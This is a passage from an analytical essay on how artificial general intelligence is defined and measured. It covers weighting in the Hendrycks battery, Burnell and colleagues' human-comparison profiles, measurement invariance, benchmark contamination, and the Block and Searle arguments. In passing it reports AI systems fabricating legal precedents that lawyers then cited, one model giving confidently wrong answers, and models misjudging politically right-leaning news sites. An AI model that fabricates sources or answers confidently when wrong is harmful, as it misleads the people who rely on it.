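One such workaround relies on the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. Windows are now long enough to hold a whole codebase, so a model can answer questions about the code as if it remembered it. In the terms of the battery, the model is using working memory in place of long-term storage, like a person with amnesia who rereads their entire diary before every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.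 They don't measure where it breaks down, so that last claim is an argument about how the method scales, not an experimental result. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters based on experience.

The other workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the harness supplies the model with search results or documents. This reduces hallucination because the model can copy the answer instead of recalling it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two separate problems: the model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable record of its interactions. Looking up documents may solve the first problem for practical purposes, but it helps less with the second, because a system that has worked with someone for a month needs a record of what happened, in what order, and what has changed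 since. Whether notes kept by the harness could amount to such a record is a separate dispute.

### After 2025

These scores date from 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, also relied on the 2025 results when it concluded that the systems tested do not pass. It adds that the definition leaves unclear whether answering prompts is enough to meet it. Most of the battery consists of prompted tasks, though one memory item requires a system to apply a user's preferences a week later without a reminder.

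The closest thing to an update from the authors is a forecast. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argued that AI was about halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. In a later, undated note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Adam Khoja, who is also a co-author of the definition, wrote that the latest models had made him more confident of his forecast: a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He evidently didn't think that the newer models were there yet. (Strictly, 95 wouldn't be AGI either.)

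The most visible progress has been in mathematics, but GPT-5 already had full marks there, so GPT-6 Astra's success on FrontierMath would not raise its total score.

Reasoning has probably improved too. GPT-5 missed the one point for adaptation, which a system earns by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues link this item to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the test, compared the recorded reasoning of two 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a working strategy for each game and catalogued their errors. That analysis is already dated, because *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September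 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard harness. The card-sorting test is a different task, but a system this good at working out hidden rules has a good chance of earning the point.

Even so, perfect scores in general knowledge and reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 per cent to 61. To get much higher, it would have to improve in memory, vision, hearing or speed.

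It is less clear whether any current model would earn the four points for hallucination, which are awarded only for a hallucination rate below 5 per cent on SimpleQA without a search engine. GPT-5.5 led several benchmarks at release but was more inclined than its rivals to give wrong answers confidently. Neither fact shows whether any current model meets that threshold.

### Are equal weights arbitrary?

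Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability equal weight, so mathematics and hearing each count for a tenth of the total score. Nothing in psychology implies these proportions, and they concede that many other weightings are possible. They chose equal weights partly to reward breadth and partly because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning are good predictors of performance on other tests, which would be a reason to weight them more heavily, but that correlation may not hold in AI systems.

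*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes different weights, based on how strongly each ability is associated with *g* in people and how likely it is to be a bottleneck. Reasoning gets 14 per cent, hearing 8 and speed 6. The author calls the numbers illustrative. Applying them to the scores above gives GPT-5 about 64 per cent and GPT-4 about 30, a modest change that still leaves GPT-5 far short of 100 per cent.

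A system needs full marks on every component, so the weights don't change the verdict, whether hearing counts for 10 per cent or for 1. They do change how far away a system appears to be, and here the objection has merit. "57 per cent of the way to AGI" sounds like a distance, but another reasonable weighting scheme would give a different number. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total could mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple sum.

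How the list is divided matters as much as the weights. Long-term storage and retrieval count as two of the ten components here, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total. *From Checklists to Clusters* points out that CHC theory has a single broad factor covering both. Counting them as one component would have halved their weight and raised GPT-5's score, since it got only 4 of the 20 points for the pair. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce the ten components to two, reasoning and acquired knowledge, to keep their mathematics manageable.

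### Do minds need speed and hearing?

A deaf person can be as well educated and intelligent as anyone, but would lose most of the points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory. Someone who thinks slowly but well would lose points for speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list, and Chen and colleagues consider it irrelevant.

The likely reply is that the battery describes the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, which is more than a person needs to count as intelligent. Hearing and processing speed are both broad abilities in CHC theory, and leaving them out because machines are bad at them would defeat the purpose of using a list made for people. This explains why the battery includes them, but it doesn't show that a system without them lacks general intelligence.

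Three of the ten points for auditory processing depend on the system's own voice, and two of those three depend on whether it sounds natural rather than robotic. Stephen Hawking would have lost those two points because his speech synthesiser sounded robotic. Scoring the voice also fits awkwardly with Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to leave out touch and movement.

Still, little depends on this in GPT-5's case. If both components are removed, it has 48 points out of 80, or 60 per cent.

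### Does the battery copy the human pattern?

A more basic complaint is that the battery measures resemblance to people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, illustrates this with the tines, an alien species in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts by high-pitched sound and forms one person as intelligent as a human. The post argues that an AI built the same way, from parts that are stupid alone and clever together, would be an AGI but would fail the battery because the testers would have switched some of its parts off.

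The post also questions the testers' choice of which aids to allow. They disable internet search and other external tools for the memory tests, on the grounds that these cover for a weakness. But they let GPT-5 write out intermediate steps before it answers some questions, which arguably uses its strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer the second point by saying that search brings in outside information, while the intermediate steps come from the model itself, and that a person who works out a sum on paper is still doing the sum. They do allow search for questions about current affairs, since a well-educated adult keeps up with the news and a model's training data stops at some date. Their principle seems to be that a tool is off limits when it would do the very thing being tested. However, they never state this as a general rule, and a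 tester would need one to decide whether to allow a new kind of tool.

The Tines, whose minds each span several bodies, are less of a problem for the definition than they appear. The definition doesn't require a system to be indivisible, and the authors themselves suggest adding a module for long-term memory. They disable "external tools", so whether a part is allowed depends on whether it counts as external. The definition doesn't settle that, which is a real gap but not a built-in bias towards minds housed in a single skull.

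The remaining complaint is that a machine could be very capable in ways that CHC theory never considered and get no marks for them. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably accept this, since they set out to define human-level AI. But the battery departs from that human standard in one place. It gives three points for producing pictures and short films on request, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish, which few well-educated adults could do. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that people usually need tools to make complicated images, but they include the item because they consider turning abstract ideas into new visual material a critical part of general intelligence today.

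## The case for no verdict until people and machines take the same tests

Without results from people on the whole of Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, it is hard to say how a real well-educated adult would score. Burnell and colleagues think existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI generally lack good comparisons with people and leave out parts of human cognition. Their March 2026 paper describes how testers should fill both gaps, but it gives only hypothetical example profiles and no scores for real systems.

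### Ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues draw their list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which need several of the others at once.

| Faculty | What it covers | An ability it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses | Separating two sounds heard together |
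| Generation | Producing speech, text and actions | Using a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a task by watching someone do it |
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | Remembering to get milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation of some observations |
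| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards a goal | Suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles in a particular domain | Working out how objects will move |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Negotiating with someone whose goals conflict |

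Working memory comes under executive functions because it involves using information as well as holding it. Forgetting counts as an ability because a system that never discards outdated information has more trouble retrieving what it needs. Text needs special treatment because a language model receives it directly, without recognizing letters and words by sight. Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on the page.

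They call the list a starting point. Some aspects of human cognition may turn out not to matter in machines, and researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### From tests to a profile

Testing begins with a broad set of tasks, including several for each faculty in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Some tasks should test a single faculty, so that a failure shows which faculty is weak. The questions should be kept private, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, which a test designed only to challenge experts would leave out.

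A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a wide range of people but include only adults who have finished secondary school, because they also want to predict how systems will do in situations that call for adult knowledge and some schooling.

In the last stage, testers draw up the machine's profile of percentages. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles:

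- A system below the median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real situations. (This is a bar that plenty of people in the sample would presumably miss.)
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though even this result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

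Testers also have to report how uncertain each position is. A system can give very different answers when it repeats a task, so a single run might put it well above or below its usual level.

### The missing tests

Nobody could fill in such a profile in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are enough. They found useful ones for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also fully public, so a model might have trained on the questions.

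To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers promised results for 1 June. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the entrant zxsimon describes winning the executive-functions prize with a teammate. However, someone still has to give the new tests to a representative sample of people. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a full ten-faculty profile of any system.

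*AwarenessBench* (September 2026) provides partial results for metacognition. It compares 18 language models with three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions. The models tended to lag behind people in metacognition and self-awareness, and some functions in these areas didn't improve in step with the overall score. The researchers say that much larger human groups would make the results more meaningful.

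In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness. They gave 54 models text versions of 13 standard psychological tasks and compared the results with data from the original human studies. Most models' reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. When the models could bet on their answers, most of them, including accurate ones, placed the same bet every time. All 54 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the study didn't cover the leading proprietary systems, such as GPT-6 Astra.

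### The same score, a different ability

Giving people and machines the same test may not be enough, because the test can measure different things in each. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to AI systems to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

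In a digit span test, for example, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the test-taker repeats it from memory. Most adults manage about seven. They can't listen again, so the score is a fair sign of how much they can hold in mind. A language model usually receives the digits as text, which is still in its input when it answers, so it can copy out fifty without having to hold them in mind as a person does.

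Suppose a woman and a language model are equally good at keeping track of things that change. Each can follow four playing cards as the players swap them, but loses track at five. On a digit span test, she scores 6 and the model scores 50. Someone who compared the model's score with human norms would wrongly conclude that it had an exceptional working memory and could easily follow ten cards.

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance: a score must mean the same level of ability in both groups. Formally, let ξ be the ability and X the score. The test is invariant with respect to a group g if

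F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, among test-takers of equal ability, belonging to the group makes no difference to the scores. In the example, ξ is the same for the woman and the model, but their scores are far apart. Psychologists usually check this condition when they suspect a test of bias against some group of people. A mathematics test with long, wordy questions, for instance, may underrate people who are still learning the language.

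Leaving the digits on the screen for the woman too would be fairer, but it wouldn't make the comparison useful, because almost everybody would then get full marks and the test would no longer measure memory.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran into the same problem with a test of spatial working memory. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens them one at a time. Once found, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player remembers earlier moves to avoid boxes that can't contain it. A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next unless the harness supplies it, so Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models a full record of the game. They say that the models then no longer need to hold information, only to use it.

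Eleven people also took the test, with and without the record. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable errors, and 1 is perfect. People averaged 0.90 without the record and 0.98 with it, so remembering was most of the difficulty for them. Several models, by contrast, scored close to zero on the harder picture version even with the record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text containing the same information.

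Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while models struggle to use what they already have. GPT-5's jump suggests that some of the models' difficulty is in reading pictures instead. Either way, people and models lost marks for different reasons. The models were also less consistent than a single score suggests. On the easier picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

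### Evidence from personality tests

The most direct checks of measurement invariance in language models come from personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues use a simple model of how a person's answer to one question depends on the trait behind it:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here α is a baseline, ε is random noise, and λ, the factor loading, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If X and ξ are both standardized, λ² is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains.

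One questionnaire item, meant to measure open-mindedness, is about whether a person is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation in their answers. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire a hundred times and found a loading of 0.25, so open-mindedness, as psychologists measure it in people, explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's answers.

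Other researchers have found similar failures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with opposite statements about themselves. Translating a question into another language can also shift a model's score by 5 to 20 per cent. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

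These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability. Test-takers describe themselves on a personality questionnaire, and a model can produce any description, but it has to find the right answer to a reasoning puzzle. So personality tests may well fail on language models even if some ability tests work.

The check is also harder to run on machines. Estimating a loading takes many test-takers, and Sühr and colleagues treated a hundred runs of one model as if they were a hundred people, which they admit is disputable. Researchers could test many different models instead, but this raises other difficulties. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had built many of them from the same few originals, and nobody has established what a representative sample of language models would be. Requiring researchers to demonstrate invariance before anyone interprets a score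 could therefore postpone a verdict indefinitely.

### Intelligence tests for machines

An IQ shows where a person stands in the human population, with 100 as the average, so giving a machine an IQ assumes that human norms apply to it. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the best-known clinical intelligence test. The researchers adapted parts of the test for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers by the official criteria and converted the scores into percentiles of the human population.

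The researchers chose subtests that cover verbal comprehension, reasoning about pictures, and working memory, but left out processing speed, which the full test includes. They turned the questions into text or multimodal prompts, so a high percentile on digit span, one of the three working-memory subtests, would be open to the objection about rereading. The objection is weaker for vocabulary or for finding the missing part of a picture, because people normally keep the question in view for those too.

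Haznitrama and colleagues used Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles that Hendrycks and colleagues also use. They tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 140 puzzles made of pictures and 200 made of letters and symbols. People averaged 81 per cent on the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but 43 to 44 per cent on the text puzzles in a small pilot with nine people for each answer format. The models did better on text than on pictures, and the best of them matched or beat people on text. Since people did better than the models on pictures, the choice of format could change which ranked first.

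The answer format also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4 got 56 per cent of the text puzzles right when it chose from eight options, which is above the human average, but 38.5 per cent when it had to write the answer itself, which is below. GPT-5 improved from 54 to 60.5 per cent when it had to write the answer. This is good evidence that tests should use several formats, as Burnell and colleagues demand. However, nine people are far too few to establish a human level.

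Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether people and models found the same versions of the tests difficult. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations with the human pattern were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as those between individual people. For the other eight models, the correlations were near zero or negative. The result for the two strongest models gives some reason to think that human tests may become more suitable for machines as they improve, though eleven people and two models are too few to establish a trend.

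Hou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently closer to people. One of their tasks was the n-back, in which a test-taker sees a series of items and says whether each matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Some items are lures, which match an item at the wrong distance. Both people and models wrongly reported matches more often on lures than on control items, but the models also made far more false alarms on ordinary items that matched nothing relevant. A researcher who checked only whether lures had an effect would have concluded that models behave like people on this task.

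Hou and colleagues also sorted their tasks into cognitive groups in advance, and found that these groups predicted the models' results no more reliably than random groups of the same size. This is awkward for any definition that takes its list of capacities from human psychology. If a machine's results on two memory tasks are no more closely related than its results on a memory task and a reasoning task, a single "memory" score may not describe it well. The finding comes from 13 tasks and open-weight models, so a larger set of tasks might still reveal groups like the human ones.

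### Questions the system has seen before

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. People can cheat in the same way, so psychologists keep intelligence test questions confidential. Language models are much more exposed to the problem because they train on a large part of the internet, and developers can include a published test by accident.

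Sühr and colleagues describe a related problem that researchers call "benchmaxxing," in which developers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. They also cite work by other researchers who recreated two well-known test sets for image classifiers with new pictures. The classifiers mostly kept their ranking, but their accuracy was very different on the new pictures than on the old ones.

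A developer comparing two models may need only their ranking, but a human-normed definition requires a model's actual score, to see whether it is above or below the human score. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People have learned from something else, so a machine that beats them on one version of a task may lose to them on the next.

Private questions and new ones both reduce the risk. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a program to generate their text puzzles, so the models are unlikely to have seen those particular puzzles. The best models still did at least as well as people, which memorised answers can hardly explain. Practice on similar puzzles might explain it, just as doing thousands of Raven's matrices would give a person an unfair advantage.

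### Do the scores share a common factor?

If all of a machine's abilities rose and fell together, testers could measure a few and infer the rest. The correlations between models' benchmark scores suggest that abilities do partly rise and fall together.

The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), whose first author was also Burnell, covered only 29 models. It used factor analysis, the method psychologists use to look for *g*, and found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Later in 2023, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in a much larger sample, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Krakauer has since found one too, as have Haznitrama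 and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | One benchmark collection | Separate factors; the largest explains 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Krakauer, main set | 19 | 5 | One component explains 90% |
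| Krakauer, models since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | One component explains 64% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a large general factor in hundreds of models is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

The factor's meaning is less certain. Ilić and Gignac think it reflects achievement more than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly test what a model has learned and give little evidence of how it handles new problems. Sühr and colleagues suggest the factor might simply be the amount of computing used in training. A model with more parameters and data does better on nearly everything, which would produce the same correlations.

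The factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A second component seemed to separate deep reasoning from broad recall. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm it, but we would expect it if developers were now improving some abilities much faster than others.

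A general factor also covers only the abilities the benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a model's average on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. But the picture version of Raven's matrices, taken alone, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. A tester who relied on the standard benchmarks would have learned almost nothing about how well a model solved visual puzzles. Both figures are rough because they come from ten models at most, but they support Burnell and colleagues' insistence on testing every faculty.

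### People take imperfect tests too

An obvious objection is that nobody holds people to this standard. Coaching raises scores on human tests, some questions favour one culture over another, and people have bad days, yet employers and universities still use the results. Chen and colleagues point out that in ordinary life we credit one another with intelligence on far less evidence.

The reply works against anyone who demands a perfect test, but it doesn't show that a machine's score means what a person's does. Psychologists have spent a century checking human scores against other tests and life outcomes. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and that independently built test batteries yield *g* factors that correlate above 0.95. That record makes even an imperfect test useful for people, but testers would have to establish a separate record for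 machines.

For example, people who pass the American bar exam can usually be relied on not to invent precedents, even though the exam hardly tests for this. Researchers reported that GPT-4 had also passed, but its result was a poor guide to how such a system would behave. Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

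Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and design new ones for it. A human-normed definition can't go that far, because it requires some comparison with people. They also ask for more than a performance-based definition requires. Under such a definition, a good score on some tasks must predict good performance on other tasks that use the same faculty in people, even if machines solve them differently. The digit-span score fails this requirement because the model can't follow five cards, which a tester can discover by giving it the cards. Burnell and colleagues' demand for several varied tasks in each faculty would catch many such cases without a formal demonstration of invariance.

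Their position also allows a negative verdict much sooner than a positive one. They expect a system to keep up with people in all ten faculties, so testers would need good results in every one to show that it qualifies, but one well-run comparison could be enough to show that it falls short. The weakness in metacognition could be enough if it appears again when testers compare the strongest current systems with a representative sample of adults.

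## The case that test performance is not intelligence

Some critics think that even if a machine scored above the median adult in all ten faculties, this would not show that it was intelligent. People do well on such tests because they understand things, but these critics argue that a machine could do well for some other reason.

People often conflate two claims about test performance and intelligence. The first is that because a language model produces its answers differently from a person, it will fail where a person would succeed. Testers can check this prediction. The second is that the way a model works disqualifies it from being intelligent even if it never fails. No test result could confirm or refute this claim, so it depends on philosophical argument.

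### A machine that looks everything up

The classic argument for disqualification comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a version of Turing's game that lasts an hour. There are only so many conversations that two people could type in that time, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies in character, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a very simple machine, which works like this:

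1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types a reply, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator types, because its programmers have written and stored the replies in advance. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

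He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius until we find out that he is copying. We usually judge intelligence by behaviour, but we revise the judgment when we learn that the behaviour is only the product of someone else's intelligence.

Block accepts that an intelligent machine could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. He objects to the table because its processing is too simple. It lacks what he calls "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits he can't say much more.

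Anyone who uses Block's argument against language models has to show that the models' processing is too poor to count as intelligent, not merely that it differs from ours.

### Why the table's size matters

The table could never exist, because it would have to cover too many conversations. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

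Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what something is, just as a definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even in a world without paper clips.

Chen and colleagues don't need that claim. They say that general intelligence best explains what current models do, and a machine too big to fit in the universe can't explain anything that actually happens. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing in a similar way. They thought he was offering a test that works in the real world, not a definition of thinking.

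The same arithmetic shows that a language model can't be a table of this kind. Even a model with a trillion parameters is far too small to store all the conversations it can handle, so it has to work out replies that nobody wrote in advance. When a model solves an unpublished mathematics problem, no programmer thought of the solution first. It may have memorised the answers to other problems, and for those the comparison with Jones is fair.

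Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how big it must be is an open question, and that language models have shown it can be smaller than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute. Maudlin made the disqualifying claim outright when he replied "No, of course not" to another commenter, who had asked whether he would ever count a system that worked very differently from people as intelligent because of its performance alone.

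Block also suggests that a machine could do as well as most people by combining a fairly small table with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA, which looks for key words. A user who types "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block points out that people also misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so an imitation needn't be perfect. This is a good reason to distrust short chats as evidence, but there is much less reason to distrust a system that also writes working code.

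McDermott doubts that the table would be as stupid as a toaster. If scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, a computer could convert it into a table by applying fixed rules that change how a program works but not what it outputs, much as existing software rewrites code to make it run faster. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credited the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them.

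He is right that the table's intelligence need not come from a team of writers. The rest of the argument is less convincing, because the conversion would do all the working out in advance and leave a machine that only looks things up. Block says in a note that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote, since its processing would be equally simple. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument for a different reason. It argues that the machine's use of language, not its internal workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

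### The Chinese room

In his Chinese room argument, from the 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle imagines himself in a room with rules in English for manipulating Chinese symbols. He doesn't know any Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running those rules as a program would do, but he still doesn't understand the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

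The usual reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about this.

Block's argument rules out only one very simple kind of program, while Searle's rules out every program, however rich its processing. (Block disagrees with Searle and thinks some programs with richer processing would be intelligent.) But the Chinese room doesn't predict any failures, because in Searle's story the answers are always good. Ali Hasan, at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues never address the Chinese room, although it conflicts with their account of world models. The room could answer questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, which is all their account requires.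 This omission is a gap in an argument about understanding, but it matters less for a definition based only on performance.

### A reply in *Nature*

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus responded to Chen and colleagues' comment with a short letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they accuse others of redefining AGI and say that Chen and colleagues mistake good results on particular tasks for intelligence.

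Critics argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out most of the context that the skill would have in real life, and that developers can train a model for the test. *Defining Intelligence* also argues that current training and testing are likely to produce "artificial achievement or expertise" rather than artificial intelligence.

Their best example is a 2025 study of medical models. The models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the material. A model that can answer a question about a scan without the scan must be getting its answer from something else, perhaps the wording of the question. Its high score would then be a poor guide to how it would perform in a hospital. This is good evidence for the prediction that an unsuitable process leads to failures, and the researchers found it by testing behaviour more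 carefully.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a classic 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do it with pictures they had never seen before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't show that pigeons are capable of abstraction or flexible reasoning. That seems right, but sorting photographs is a single task. If the same pigeons could also explain what the people were doing and plan an event for them, the experimenters would have to reconsider whether pigeons can reason flexibly.

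The economic evidence is weaker. It includes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from AI. Neither compares AI with people on any mental task, and firms may be slow to adopt even a very capable system or may find it too expensive.

The letter also moves between the two claims. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems are brittle and depend too much on how a user words a prompt, and testers can check those predictions. They also say that similar behaviour, by itself, gives "no insight" into whether the underlying process supports judgment or reliable generalisation. That is too strong, because if a model's failure after a small change is evidence that its process is poor, then its success after many such changes must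 be at least some evidence that its process is good.

Chen and colleagues complain in their comment about critics who, each time models succeed, predict that they will fail at something slightly harder. The complaint is fair when a critic keeps changing the prediction, but not when a critic names the test beforehand and accepts the result.

### Marcus and the two standards

Marcus also signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which scores a system on what it can do. The letter supports its argument by citing that definition as a recent statement that AGI requires robustness and dependable generalisation beyond curated benchmarks.

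The two positions agree that current systems fall short. They are also partly compatible on benchmarks, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't rely on benchmark scores alone and wouldn't want to give full marks to a system that had merely trained on the answers.

A system that really does earn 100 per cent is an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whatever goes on inside it. But if behaviour gives no insight into the underlying process, as the letter says, whether that system is an AGI would still be an open question. Marcus could consistently hold that no system with the wrong kind of process will ever earn 100 per cent. His objection would then be a prediction, and a very good score on new tests would count against it.

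### How people and models judge the news

To show that similar answers can come from different processes, Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on a study Quattrociocchi co-wrote. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with ordinary people and with professional ratings of news outlets' trustworthiness from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. A preprint of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment*, gives many of the details.

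In the first part, the models read the homepages of about 2,300 English-language news sites and classified each as reliable or unreliable. The researchers didn't define "reliable" for them. In the preprint's figures, three of the models matched NewsGuard's ratings on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini classified 33 per cent of those as unreliable.

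The models were also more likely to reject reliable sites that leaned politically right. This happened even when they had no page content to judge, which suggests that they relied partly on associations from their training. This finding is the study's best evidence that the models' process causes a particular kind of error.

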